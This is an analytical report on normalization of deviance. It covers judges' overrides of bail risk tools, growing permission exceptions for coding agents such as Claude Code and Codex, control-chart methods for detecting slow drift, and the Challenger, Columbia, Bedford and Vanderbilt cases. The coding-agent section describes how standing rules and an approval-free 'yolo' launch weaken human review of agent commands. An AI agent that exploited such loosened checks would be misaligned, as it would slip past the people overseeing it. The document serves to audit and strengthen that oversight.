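| | Judge saw the assessment | Judge did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 948 | 943 |
| Released on a signed promise, with no cash | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Missed a court date | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| New criminal activity | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| New violent criminal activity | 6.3% | 5.2% |

A trial of this size could have missed a change of about four percentage points in release decisions, which is as large as the rise in releases in Kentucky. Judges who saw the assessment in half their cases may also have learned from it and applied the lessons to the other half, which would hide some of its effect. These figures are preliminary because the trial continued assigning cases for 30 months and the A2J Lab, the Harvard group evaluating it, planned a two-year follow-up.

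A small average effect can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. They also concluded that its recommendations might be harsher than necessary unless a community puts a very high priority on preventing new crimes.

A departure rate doesn't show whether a tool changed judges' decisions. In the Dane County trial, judges who followed the recommendation would mostly have made the same decision without it, but an ordinary log would have recorded every match as compliance. Withholding the recommendation in a random share of cases shows how much of the agreement the tool produced. Kentucky's law probably had more effect because it called for decisions that judges weren't already making, whereas Dane County's judges were releasing three-quarters of defendants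 without cash before they saw a score.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They separated three questions that people often combine: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with its help. Even a tool that predicts better than judges won't affect their decisions if they ignore it.

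Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite accuracy scores of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that if one defendant goes on to reoffend and another doesn't, the tool ranks the reoffender as riskier 70 percent of the time. It gets the other 30 percent wrong, so plenty of overrides are worth making. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only limited evidence about when judges' overrides improve decisions and when they worsen them.

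### Whether departures are errors

Goh and colleagues consider most of New York's departures mistakes. Among released defendants whom the tool had recommended for release on recognizance, 90 percent attended every court date. Judges were nevertheless much less likely to follow that recommendation when a defendant had a criminal record or unstable housing. The score already includes both factors, so judges were in effect counting them twice. Goh and colleagues recommend training judges in how the tool works but leaving them free to depart from it in unusual cases.

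Inconsistency between judges supports the same view. In nonviolent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance, judges granted it 72 percent of the time in the Bronx and 39 to 43 percent of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations up to 66 percent of the time, and a federal court found the cash-bail system there unconstitutional. *Judging Risk* explains that the appeals court agreed because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

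The opposing argument is that judges have to consider more than the one or two outcomes a tool predicts. New York law requires judges to set the conditions needed to bring a defendant back to court, but also to consider firearm use, violations of protection orders and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. A judge who sets bail for someone accused of violating a protection order may be departing from the tool because the statute lists such violations. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this tension but argue that the law's stated purpose should prevail.

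Judges can also have good reasons to be more lenient than the tool. The mid-Atlantic city's tool recommended jail for anyone with the top new-arrest score, even if the charge was a misdemeanor. The people whom judges released against that recommendation were more likely to face drug or traffic charges. A judge might accept that such a person will probably be arrested again and still think the likely offense too minor to justify months in jail. Measures of predictive accuracy can't show whether that judge is right, because the question is what risk is worth accepting.

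These arguments are a weaker defense of departures that fall unequally by race. In New York, the tool recommended release on recognizance for 87 percent of Black defendants and 85 percent of white defendants. When it made that recommendation in a violent felony case, judges followed it for 26 percent of Black defendants and 43 percent of white defendants. The 17-point gap shrank to nine points after Goh and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, housing and other factors. The adjustment explains part of the gap but doesn't justify it, because judges gave those factors more weight than the evidence supports. The Intercept reported on a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a "moderate" score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black.

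Judges' discretion sometimes narrows racial gaps. Among defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct, about a third of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied had smaller disparities than the tool, and the judges with the most accurate overrides tended to be fairer too. Equal recommendation rates across racial groups don't prove that a tool is fair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that criminal justice data carry the biases of the institutions that produced them, so a longer arrest record may partly reflect where the police patrol.

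The same doubt applies to rearrest as a measure of whether a judge was right. The police can arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones. If they watch one neighborhood more closely, its residents will look riskier, and a judge who corrects for this by releasing more of them may look less accurate than the tool. Missed court dates are less affected because courts record them directly. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, so biased policing is unlikely to explain most of the judges' poor performance. A missed date is still ambiguous, because the person may have fled or may just have had no way to get to court.

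## Measuring a steady growth of exceptions

The early gains from Kentucky's 2011 law faded over several years, too gradually for any single month to look alarming. To catch such a slow change, an auditor has to repeat the same counts for a long time, compare them with a fixed baseline, and rule out other explanations.

### What to count

Suppose a software team starts the year with 30 standing exceptions for its coding agent. Each quarter the agent runs 10,000 commands that a person should check, according to the team's handbook.

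| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New exceptions | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Exceptions renewed, of those that came up for review | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Exceptions in force at the end | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Commands that ran under an exception | 2,000 (20%) | 2,500 (25%) | 6,000 (60%) |

The number of exceptions in force doubles over the three quarters because the team adds 12 each quarter and drops only two at each review. Counting only new exceptions would miss this growth, since that number stays the same. The last row matters most because it measures how much of the work the handbook no longer governs. It jumps in the third quarter because one of the new rules covers the whole Python interpreter.

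The team therefore also needs to record how much each exception permits. A simple scale might run from one exact command, through one command with any options, to anything at all. The rating has to reflect what a command can do, because its name can be misleading. UpGuard (2026), a cybersecurity company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had posted publicly on GitHub, and 29 percent of them allowed any use of `find`. That command searches for files, but it also has an option that runs any other command on the system.

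Renewals are useful only if exceptions expire, because an expiry date forces someone to decide again. A renewal rate near 100 percent is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, since the team may still need every exception or may be renewing them without reading them. If a team renews the same exception year after year, it should either change the written rule or enforce it.

The share of commands that skip the check also depends on the denominator. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Codex's reviewer with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The 9,280 aren't exceptions, because the sandbox still restricted them. If a saved rule let half of the 720 skip review, those 360 would be only 3.6 percent of all actions but 50 percent of the actions the review was meant to cover.

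Refusal rates can stay level while this share grows. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines. Sandboxing and lists of preapproved commands already cover many commands, so only a small fraction of actions reach the reviewer. If users kept adding commands to those lists, the reviewer could keep blocking about 4 percent of a shrinking number of actions.

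An AI developer could count exceptions to its own safety rules in the same way, such as a requirement to finish certain tests before releasing a model. It could publish how many waivers it granted in a year, how many it renewed, and what share of its releases relied on a waiver. Counts of users' permission rules can't substitute for these, because users and developers make decisions about different risks.

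### Control charts and slow changes

A control chart for a rate needs a baseline *p* and the number of decisions in each period, *n*. The usual upper limit is three standard errors above the baseline:

upper limit = *p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a department handles 500 decisions a week and makes exceptions in an average of 4 percent of them, or 20 a week, one standard error is about 0.88 percentage points. The upper limit, three standard errors above the average, is about 6.6 percent. If nothing changes, the weekly rate will exceed that limit by chance in only about one week in 500. If the average rate suddenly doubles to 8 percent, the weekly rate will probably exceed the limit in the first week.

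The chart is much less sensitive to a slow rise. If the underlying rate goes up by 0.1 points a week, it takes about 26 weeks to reach the limit, and by then the department has made about 175 more exceptions than it would have at the old rate. Random variation will usually push one week's figure over the limit sooner, with about an even chance of this by week 16. But the next week's figure will probably be back within the limits, so a busy manager may dismiss the high one as a blip.

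The department can make the problem worse by recalculating the baseline from recent weeks. An average of the previous 12 weeks trails a steady rise by six and a half weeks, so here the baseline is only 0.65 points below the current underlying rate. After a year, that rate has more than doubled to 9.2 percent, but the baseline has risen to about 8.6 percent and the upper limit to about 12.3 percent, so the underlying rate stays below the limit. Random variation still gives each week roughly a 2 percent chance of crossing it, so the department could easily go a year without an alarm. The recalculation has the same effect as the normalization of deviance that Vaughan describes, because last month's exceptions become part of the standard for this month's.

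A safer baseline comes from a period when someone checked practice against the written rule. It should stay fixed until the organization deliberately changes the policy or the software, and the chart should show the date of and reason for any new baseline. If the old baseline also stays on the chart, later readers can see how far practice has moved in total, even if each change seemed reasonable.

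### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects slow changes sooner because it carries each week's excess forward. The auditor calculates

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *K*)

where *x*ₜ is the number of exceptions in week *t* and *K* is an allowance a little above the baseline. A week above the allowance adds to the total, and a week below it subtracts, but the total never falls below zero. The auditor investigates when it passes a threshold, *H*.

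A common choice for *K* is halfway between the baseline and the smallest rise worth detecting. For the department with 20 exceptions a week, detecting a rise to 25 gives an allowance of 22.5. A threshold of five standard deviations of the weekly count is about 22. With the same rise of 0.1 points a week and no random variation, the total grows like this:

| Week | Exceptions | Excess over 22.5 | Running total |
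|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 24 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 11 | 25.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 14 | 27 | 4.5 | 22.5 |

The total passes the threshold in week 14, when the rate is 5.4 percent. The same smooth rise would take nearly twice as long to cross the limit on the ordinary control chart. Real counts vary, so the alarm could come a few weeks earlier or later. These settings also produce fewer false alarms than the control chart.

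The last week in which the total was zero gives a rough starting date for the change. Here that is week 5, a few weeks after the rise began, but close enough to show which month's software updates and staff changes to examine. A second running total can add up the weeks with unusually *few* overrides. In a log of recommendations, a slow decline in overrides could mean that reviewers have stopped reading them.

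### Holding the mix of cases fixed

An alert at Sanford Health, a health system based in South Dakota, provides real data to chart over time. Some people have gene variants that make them clear certain anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and celecoxib, unusually slowly. When a clinician orders one of these drugs for such a patient, the software interrupts, removes the order by default and offers another painkiller. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied 2,361 of these alerts. They counted an override whenever the clinician kept the drug without reducing the dose.

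The last column here gives control limits based on the overall override rate of 37.4 percent:

| Year | Alerts | Overrides | Override rate | Control limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (from May) | 232 | 92 | 40% | 28–47% |
| 2021 | 413 | 148 | 36% | 30–44% |
| 2022 | 513 | 174 | 34% | 31–44% |
| 2023 | 591 | 225 | 38% | 31–43% |
| 2024 | 612 | 243 | 40% | 31–43% |

Every year falls within the limits, and Massmann and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between years. The limits should be wider, because 978 patients accounted for all the alerts and repeated alerts for one patient aren't independent. The rise from 34 to 40 percent after 2022 deserves watching but isn't yet evidence of drift.

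A steady override rate can also hide a change, because these alerts cover very different situations. Clinicians overrode 60 percent of the alerts for patients who already had a prescription for one of the drugs on record, compared with about 4 percent for first prescriptions. The rate was about three-quarters if the patient had received such a prescription within the previous 409 days. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many patients are already taking the drugs.

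To separate a change in patients from a change in behavior, an auditor calculates the override rate within each group, then combines the groups in the same proportions every year. This example uses rounded versions of Sanford's two rates and invents two possible second years:

| | Share of alerts with a prior prescription | Override rate, prior prescription | Override rate, first prescription | Overall rate | Rate with the first year's mix |
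|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60% | 60% | 4% | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Second year, only the patients change | 70% | 60% | 4% | 43.2% | 37.6% |
| Second year, clinicians also change | 50% | 70% | 6% | 38.0% | 44.4% |

When only the mix of patients changes, the overall rate rises by almost six points, even though clinicians treat each kind of patient exactly as before. In the last row, clinicians override more often for both kinds of patient, but the overall rate barely changes because fewer alerts involve a prior prescription. Only the last column shows which year behavior changed.

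In April 2023 Sanford also stopped showing the alerts in surgical areas, where the orders were active only briefly. Clinicians in general surgery had overridden only 17 percent of their alerts. If the suppressed alerts were overridden about as rarely, removing them would have raised the overall override rate even if nobody had become more willing to override. That could account for part of the increase after 2022, though it's impossible to tell how much from the yearly totals alone.

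The same method works for users. A company whose staff doubles can limit the comparison to people present in both periods, so newcomers don't distort the trend. To check a software update, it can run a saved set of old requests through the new version and count how many prompts appear. If an update makes a coding agent propose twice as many deletions, refusals may rise even if the user's standards haven't changed.

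Some adjustments remove the drift an auditor is trying to measure. When the developer in the earlier example saved a rule for test commands, the remaining prompts were riskier on average. An auditor who adjusted for this new mix of prompts would be treating a result of the exception as an outside cause. It is better to hold fixed the mix of all actions the agent took, including the ones nobody saw.

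### Exceptions that were routine already

A control chart is useful only if its baseline was acceptable. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records. The system restricted access by role, but staff could use an exception mechanism to open records they needed and couldn't normally see. They used it so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg concluded it could no longer count as an exception.

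The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons were uninformative or came from a preset list. The few informative reasons showed which records staff needed for ordinary work and how the hospital could provide them without an exception. The total number of exceptions doesn't show how use changed over time. Use could have been heavy from the first month and flat for years, which would suggest that the normal access rules never fitted the work, or it could have risen gradually from a low level, which would look like drift.

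Norway's auditor general found similar weaknesses when it tested four hospital trusts in 2014. According to Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, staff who wanted to open a record outside their normal access had to enter a reason, but the systems accepted any word or character. St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim had given very many employees the right to open records this way, including doctors, nurses and secretaries. None of the trusts routinely withdrew access when someone changed jobs within the organization, and some employees had access they didn't know about.

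At the University Hospital of North Norway, one employee's exception also let other staff open the record through their normal access for 24 hours. The exception would have been counted once, however many people then viewed the record. A better measure would include every viewing that the exception made possible.

All four trusts' procedures called for routine log checks, but none carried them out systematically on its own initiative. The trusts made few checks, most of them after requests from patients. Riksrevisjonen concluded that it would be almost a matter of chance whether a trust discovered an employee snooping.

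### Standing exceptions in coding agents

Coding agents provide some of the clearest recent evidence of growing exceptions. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had created a standing rule for shell commands, and that the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Simple statistics are enough to detect growth this fast. Even with a fresh sample of only 500 users each week, the share would reach a control chart's upper limit in about seven weeks.

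This growth could have happened without users becoming less careful. If half of a group already have a rule and 2 percent of the rest create their first one each week, the share with a rule will grow by about one percentage point a week, which matches Anthropic's figure. The growth would slow as fewer people without a rule remained, and the share would reach about 82 percent after another year. This calculation assumes that the group stays the same and nobody deletes a rule.

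The breadth of the rules is more worrying than their number. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which it considers essentially equivalent. If these are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone with a standing rule had one that allowed almost any command, but if they are percentages of users with rules, about half did.

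Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The session figure is the better guide to everyday practice, because the 62 percent includes even someone who tried working without prompts once, a year ago.

UpGuard's files from January 2026 give more detail about what developers had allowed:

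| Any use of this command | Share of files | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Searching for files and running other commands |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Deleting files and folders permanently |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Downloading from any web address or sending data to it |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Sending code to a shared repository |
| `python` | 14.5% | Running any Python program |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Running any shell command |

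Only 1.1 percent of the settings files, about 200, contained any rule denying a command. Developers normally keep these files off GitHub, so people who published theirs may be unusually casual about settings. Some may have had deny rules in another settings file. The collection is a single snapshot, so it can't show growth, although UpGuard observes that a broad rule tends to stay in place once someone adds it.

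UpGuard's January figure is the 14.5 percent of files that allowed Python, while Anthropic's June figure is the 43 percent of people who had interpreter rules. Because one counts files and the other counts people, they don't show that such exceptions tripled. Each project has its own file, so someone with four projects has four chances to save a Python rule. If each file had an independent 14.5 percent chance of containing one, about 47 percent of people with four projects would have at least one, so the two figures could describe the same behavior.

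The software also influences how broad the rules are. UpGuard explains that a saved rule has to cover similar commands too, so Claude Code may offer to allow a command with any options. A developer who wants to stop being asked about one Python script may end up allowing all Python scripts. If rules are getting broader, an auditor should check whether the wording of the offer changed before blaming the users.

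OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that a "sizable minority" of internal users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, but gave no percentage. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of the agent without approvals or a sandbox. People at an AI company presumably know what a Python interpreter can do, so ignorance probably isn't the main reason for such rules.

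Anthropic's series can't continue unchanged past August 14, 2026, when auto mode became the default on several plans. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules without deleting them, so a count of saved rules could keep rising while many of them have no effect. A count of prompts would fall sharply even if users had changed nothing. The auditor should start a new series on that date and count saved rules separately from active ones. Enterprise customers, for whom auto mode was optional at first, could serve as a temporary comparison group.

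### Whether experienced users supervise differently

The strongest reply to the worry about standing exceptions is that people may have replaced one kind of supervision with another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

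Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run while watching for trouble and stepping in when needed. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may also have just been adjusting it to their preferences. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favorably, as showing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

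Both readings fit the data. The increase in interruptions is hard to explain if experienced users had stopped paying attention. But people interrupt for many reasons, including a change of mind about the design, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean that users stop more dangerous actions. The rate is also measured per turn, so if experienced users assign longer tasks, each turn may contain more actions, and interruptions per action could be flat or falling.

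The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. People who reach hundreds of sessions could have been more trusting, or more inclined to interrupt, from their first day. Following the same people over time would help test this. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so Claude Code's overall averages could have changed even if no individual's behavior did.

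In the same study, interventions by Anthropic's own employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That looks like justified trust, though fewer interventions could also mean less attention. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

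Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as people interrupt it. This reduces the burden on the user but makes supervision depend partly on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

Whether interruption can replace approval depends mostly on whether people can undo the damage. Anthropic used a model to classify a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8 percent were classified as irreversible. For most of the rest, noticing a mistake a minute later may be good enough. Noticing later doesn't help with an email already sent to a customer or a deleted database with no backup. A company could reasonably let its staff supervise by interruption while still requiring approval for irreversible actions.

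Planted errors could show whether this supervision works, which the interruption rate doesn't. An auditor could display a harmless imitation of a dangerous action during sessions that run without prompts, then record how many users interrupt and how quickly. The existing prompts, which are the baseline for comparison, performed poorly in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

Even with a good result, the team from the start of the year would still be breaking its own handbook, which requires a person to check each command before it runs. The team should test whether its developers supervise better by interrupting. If they do, it should rewrite the rule to match and start a new baseline on the day the new rule takes effect.

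## How exceptions became normal before accidents

A team that breaks one of its own rules for a year without an accident may conclude that it never needed the rule. Diane Vaughan, who coined "normalization of deviance", studied how NASA reached a similar conclusion before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (2015) argues that people inside NASA repeatedly saw evidence of a problem and came to regard it as acceptable, whereas the usual account is that managers under pressure to launch knowingly risked the crew's lives.

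### Challenger's O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

In Vaughan's account, the same steps recurred for years. A sign of danger appeared, NASA formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the damage they had just accepted became part of the standard for judging the next case. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the paperwork that these steps left behind:

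| Date | What engineers found | What went on paper |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | The first erosion of a main O-ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | No tracking number, and no mention at the headquarters review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint was under pressure | A new classification as a single point of failure, then a waiver of the backup requirement in March 1983 |
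| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | A predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, a test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, and the verdict "not a constraint to future launches" |
| January 1985 | Hot gas had passed main rings on the coldest launch so far, and heat had reached a backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | A launch constraint in July, which the project manager lifted for each of the next six flights |
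| January 23, 1986 | Engineers were still working on a fix | "Problem is considered closed" |

The 1984 analysis set an allowance for a fault that had been unexpected. Its safety margin was about 5 percent, the gap between the worst erosion engineers predicted, 0.090 inches, and a test result of 0.095 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, the project manager, later described a margin of two and a half times, but he was comparing the test result with the worst erosion seen before the test in a joint between segments. The smaller figure is the relevant one because it is based on the worst damage predicted.

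The June 1985 finding should have ended the sequence, because the ring had lost more than twice the predicted maximum, which by then was 0.070 inches. NASA concluded that a weak leak test had missed a ring that could never have sealed, and that a stronger test would detect the next such ring. It put no launch constraint on the joints between segments, and one of them failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later objected that an analysis that had failed for the nozzle joint should also have been suspect for the joints between segments.

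A launch constraint was supposed to stop flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it wouldn't recur. But someone had written on the log that the project manager could lift it, so the project manager both imposed the constraint and granted all six exceptions. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem even though work on it was continuing. A Thiokol manager explained to the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request and that staff had entered the closure by mistake. Because of that entry, the constraint did not come up at the review before Challenger's last flight, and the log listed the problem as closed five days before the accident.

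Engineers at Thiokol and at NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, could have seen the problem much earlier by counting the flights with O-ring trouble. The Presidential Commission's flight table lists O-ring erosion, heating or escaping gas on two of the first eight flights whose boosters NASA recovered, and on 12 of the next 15. The increase was visible by the summer of 1984, after two flights in a row had trouble. NASA's own leak test probably caused part of the increase, because its higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty, but those holes let hot gas reach the rings. NASA headquarters received the full erosion history in August 1985, and the commission judged it detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

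The night before Challenger's launch, managers looked for a link between temperature and joint damage but compared only the flights that had damage. Among those, damage seemed to occur at any temperature. Across all 23 flights with recovered boosters, damaged or not, joints between segments had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or colder but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage only about once in 250 times. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger launched.

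Some people close to the problem never accepted the risk. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a joint failure could kill the crew, and in October a colleague began a report on the slow progress with "HELP!" Normalization fits the decisions of NASA's formal reviews better than the beliefs of every engineer, and an auditor who read only the waivers would have missed the dissent.

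NASA required projects to report launch constraints to a higher level of management, which apparently never heard of this one. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, therefore goes too far when it reports the finding that no rules were broken. Still, most of the steps were official and signed, so anyone looking only for secret violations would have found little.

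### Columbia's foam

The shuttle's design requirements also prohibited debris from critical areas of its external fuel tank, but insulating foam came off on most flights. In January 2003, a piece from the left bipod ramp, near a strut joining the tank to the orbiter, struck Columbia's wing during launch. The orbiter broke up during reentry, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with clear enough pictures, including Columbia's last. NASA had noticed only four of the six earlier losses at the time. Managers had come to call foam strikes "in-family", meaning familiar and understood. NASA's definition let them apply this label even to results outside the permitted limits if such results had occurred before and the program approved, so a breach could become easier to accept because it had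 happened before.

These losses were too rare to show a clear trend, but NASA's response to them weakened. In 1983 it classed the first known loss as an anomaly, which required someone to resolve it or show it was safe before the next launch. Staff repaired the orbiter and closed the case without correcting the cause. In October 2002, managers declined for the first time to class a known loss from the ramp as an anomaly. They instead asked for a study due after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

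The useful measure is how many launches a program allows before it has to explain a known breach. In late 2002 that number rose from zero to two, and the control board that set the deadline had all the information it needed to notice the increase.

The foam record also shows how uneven observation can distort a log. Five of the seven known losses occurred on Columbia's flights, and the board attributed this to Columbia having carried a suitable camera more often. That can't be the whole explanation, because among flights with usable pictures, Columbia still had five losses in 26 and the other orbiters had two in about 47. Chance could explain the remaining difference, since it would put at least five of the seven losses on Columbia about one time in 20.

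### The skipped checks at Bedford

On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway in Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) found that the pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on. This device holds the control surfaces still while the plane is parked. Before takeoff, pilots are supposed to move every control as far as it will go in each direction, which would have revealed the lock immediately.

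A recorder on the plane had stored data from 176 takeoffs, beginning in August 2013. The same two pilots flew them all. They made a complete check before two takeoffs, a partial check before 16, and no valid check before the other 158, including the last.

The card had been accumulating evidence for nine months, but the company had no program for reading it. The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist, and one of the two pilots was responsible for enforcing this. The company had passed safety audits in 2010 and 2012, though the 2012 auditors didn't observe a flight because none was scheduled. Observing a flight might not have helped either, since pilots may behave better with an auditor on board than on the unobserved flights the card recorded.

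The important measure was the share of takeoffs with a complete check, and anyone who read the card could have seen within a few weeks that it was close to zero. The NTSB's counts show a habit that was already settled, although the agency suggests "procedural drift", the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's term for a growing mismatch between written guidance and practice. Any drift had probably happened before the recording began. A control chart based on those nine months could therefore have looked stable, and only a comparison with the manual would have exposed the problem.

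The check was also more important than the pilots could have known, because another safeguard was defective. A mechanical stop was supposed to keep the throttles from moving more than about 6 degrees while the gust lock was on. When investigators tested nine other planes of the same model, the throttles moved 18 to 24 degrees.

To find out how common the habit was, the NTSB asked the business aviation trade association to examine flight data from other operators. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covered 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015:

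| | Bedford crew (176 takeoffs) | Industry sample (143,756 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete check | 1% | 82% |
| Partial check | 9% | 16% |
| No check | 90% | 2% |

The NTSB suspected that the Bedford crew might not be an outlier. Incomplete checks were common, but the Bedford crew skipped the check entirely about 44 times as often as the average. The sample could still include similar crews. If eight aircraft with a typical number of flights never had the check, they would account for every "no check" flight in the sample. The data were anonymous, so NBAA could not report which crews skipped the check or why. The true industry rate may also have been worse, because only about 1 percent of operators monitored flight data.

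The accident had little lasting effect on these habits. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.8 percent before the crash and 1.5 percent afterward, but it had risen back to 2 percent by the end of 2015. Partial checks didn't become significantly less common. In the three months after the NTSB published its final report, pilots failed to complete the check on 17.6 percent of flights, almost the same as before.

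### The medication cabinet at Vanderbilt

Many hospitals keep ward drugs in locked electronic cabinets. A nurse can normally take out only the drugs a pharmacist has approved for that patient, but an override gives access to other drugs in an emergency. In December 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville went to a cabinet for the sedative Versed and couldn't find it on the patient's list. The nurse used the override and mistakenly took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, and the patient died.

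The nurse later told the state nursing board that staff overrode the cabinets every day, and that the hospital had encouraged this to avoid delays from technical problems. At the nurse's criminal trial in 2022, a Vanderbilt medication-safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed those problems weeks before the death. Prosecutors emphasized the warnings the nurse had missed, including one on the vial's cap. The jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide and neglect, and the judge imposed probation. Nursing organizations objected that prosecuting mistakes would discourage people from reporting them.

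Routine overriding helps explain why using the override didn't make the nurse more cautious, but not why the nurse failed to read the label. The hospital can be responsible for the first failure and the nurse for the second. The nurse's criminal trial was poorly suited to dividing the blame between them because the hospital wasn't a defendant.

The cabinets' records could help settle part of the dispute. The hospital's pharmacy could calculate the share of non-emergency withdrawals that used an override each week. If the nurse's account is right, that share should have risen when the delays began. If it stayed high after the repair, the habit had continued after the original reason for it was gone, and the pharmacy would have had a few weeks to notice. The pharmacy could also have counted overrides for paralyzing drugs separately, because a mistake with one can kill within minutes.

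The concern extends beyond Vanderbilt. In *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 publications on these cabinets. One warned that frequent overrides outside emergencies compromise safety and contribute to medication errors.

### Does drift explain accidents?

Several researchers have proposed theories similar to Vaughan's. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes work toward the limits of safety. Scott Snook studied how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. He described "practical drift", in which separate groups adapt rules to their own work until the groups can no longer work together safely. Dekker emphasizes small steps that each seem reasonable to the people taking them.

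These theories describe different mechanisms. At NASA, managers repeatedly examined a warning and explained it away. The Bedford pilots probably had no warning to explain away. Their check had never found a problem, as far as anyone knows, and the NTSB cites research suggesting that people come to see such a check as less important. An auditor would look for the first mechanism in waivers and limits, and the second in steps that people have stopped taking.

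The main weakness of all these theories is that their best-known cases ended in disaster. Investigators who examine any large organization after an accident will probably find some rule that people had been ignoring. To judge whether this matters, they need to know how often people ignore similar rules when nothing goes wrong. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights, 49 percent of which included at least one intentional departure from procedure. Nearly all airline flights land safely, so a departure by itself is a very poor predictor of a crash.

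A fairer test compares accidents with ordinary flights. In an older NTSB study of major accidents involving crew errors, the crew had skipped a checklist or done it badly in six of the ten takeoff accidents. That share is much higher than the 18 percent of business flights with an incomplete control check, which supports the idea that skipping checks is dangerous. But the two figures come from different decades and kinds of flying, and they count different things, so they can't show how much skipping checks raises the risk.

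Hindsight makes the pattern look more obvious than it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that, during the Challenger investigation in 1986, the shuttle program's manager cited the handling of foam damage as an example of how well NASA managed risk. Seventeen years later, the board described a similar history as a failure. In a statement on SpaceRef, reviewers who criticized NASA's recovery from the Columbia accident acknowledged that hindsight permeated their own observations.

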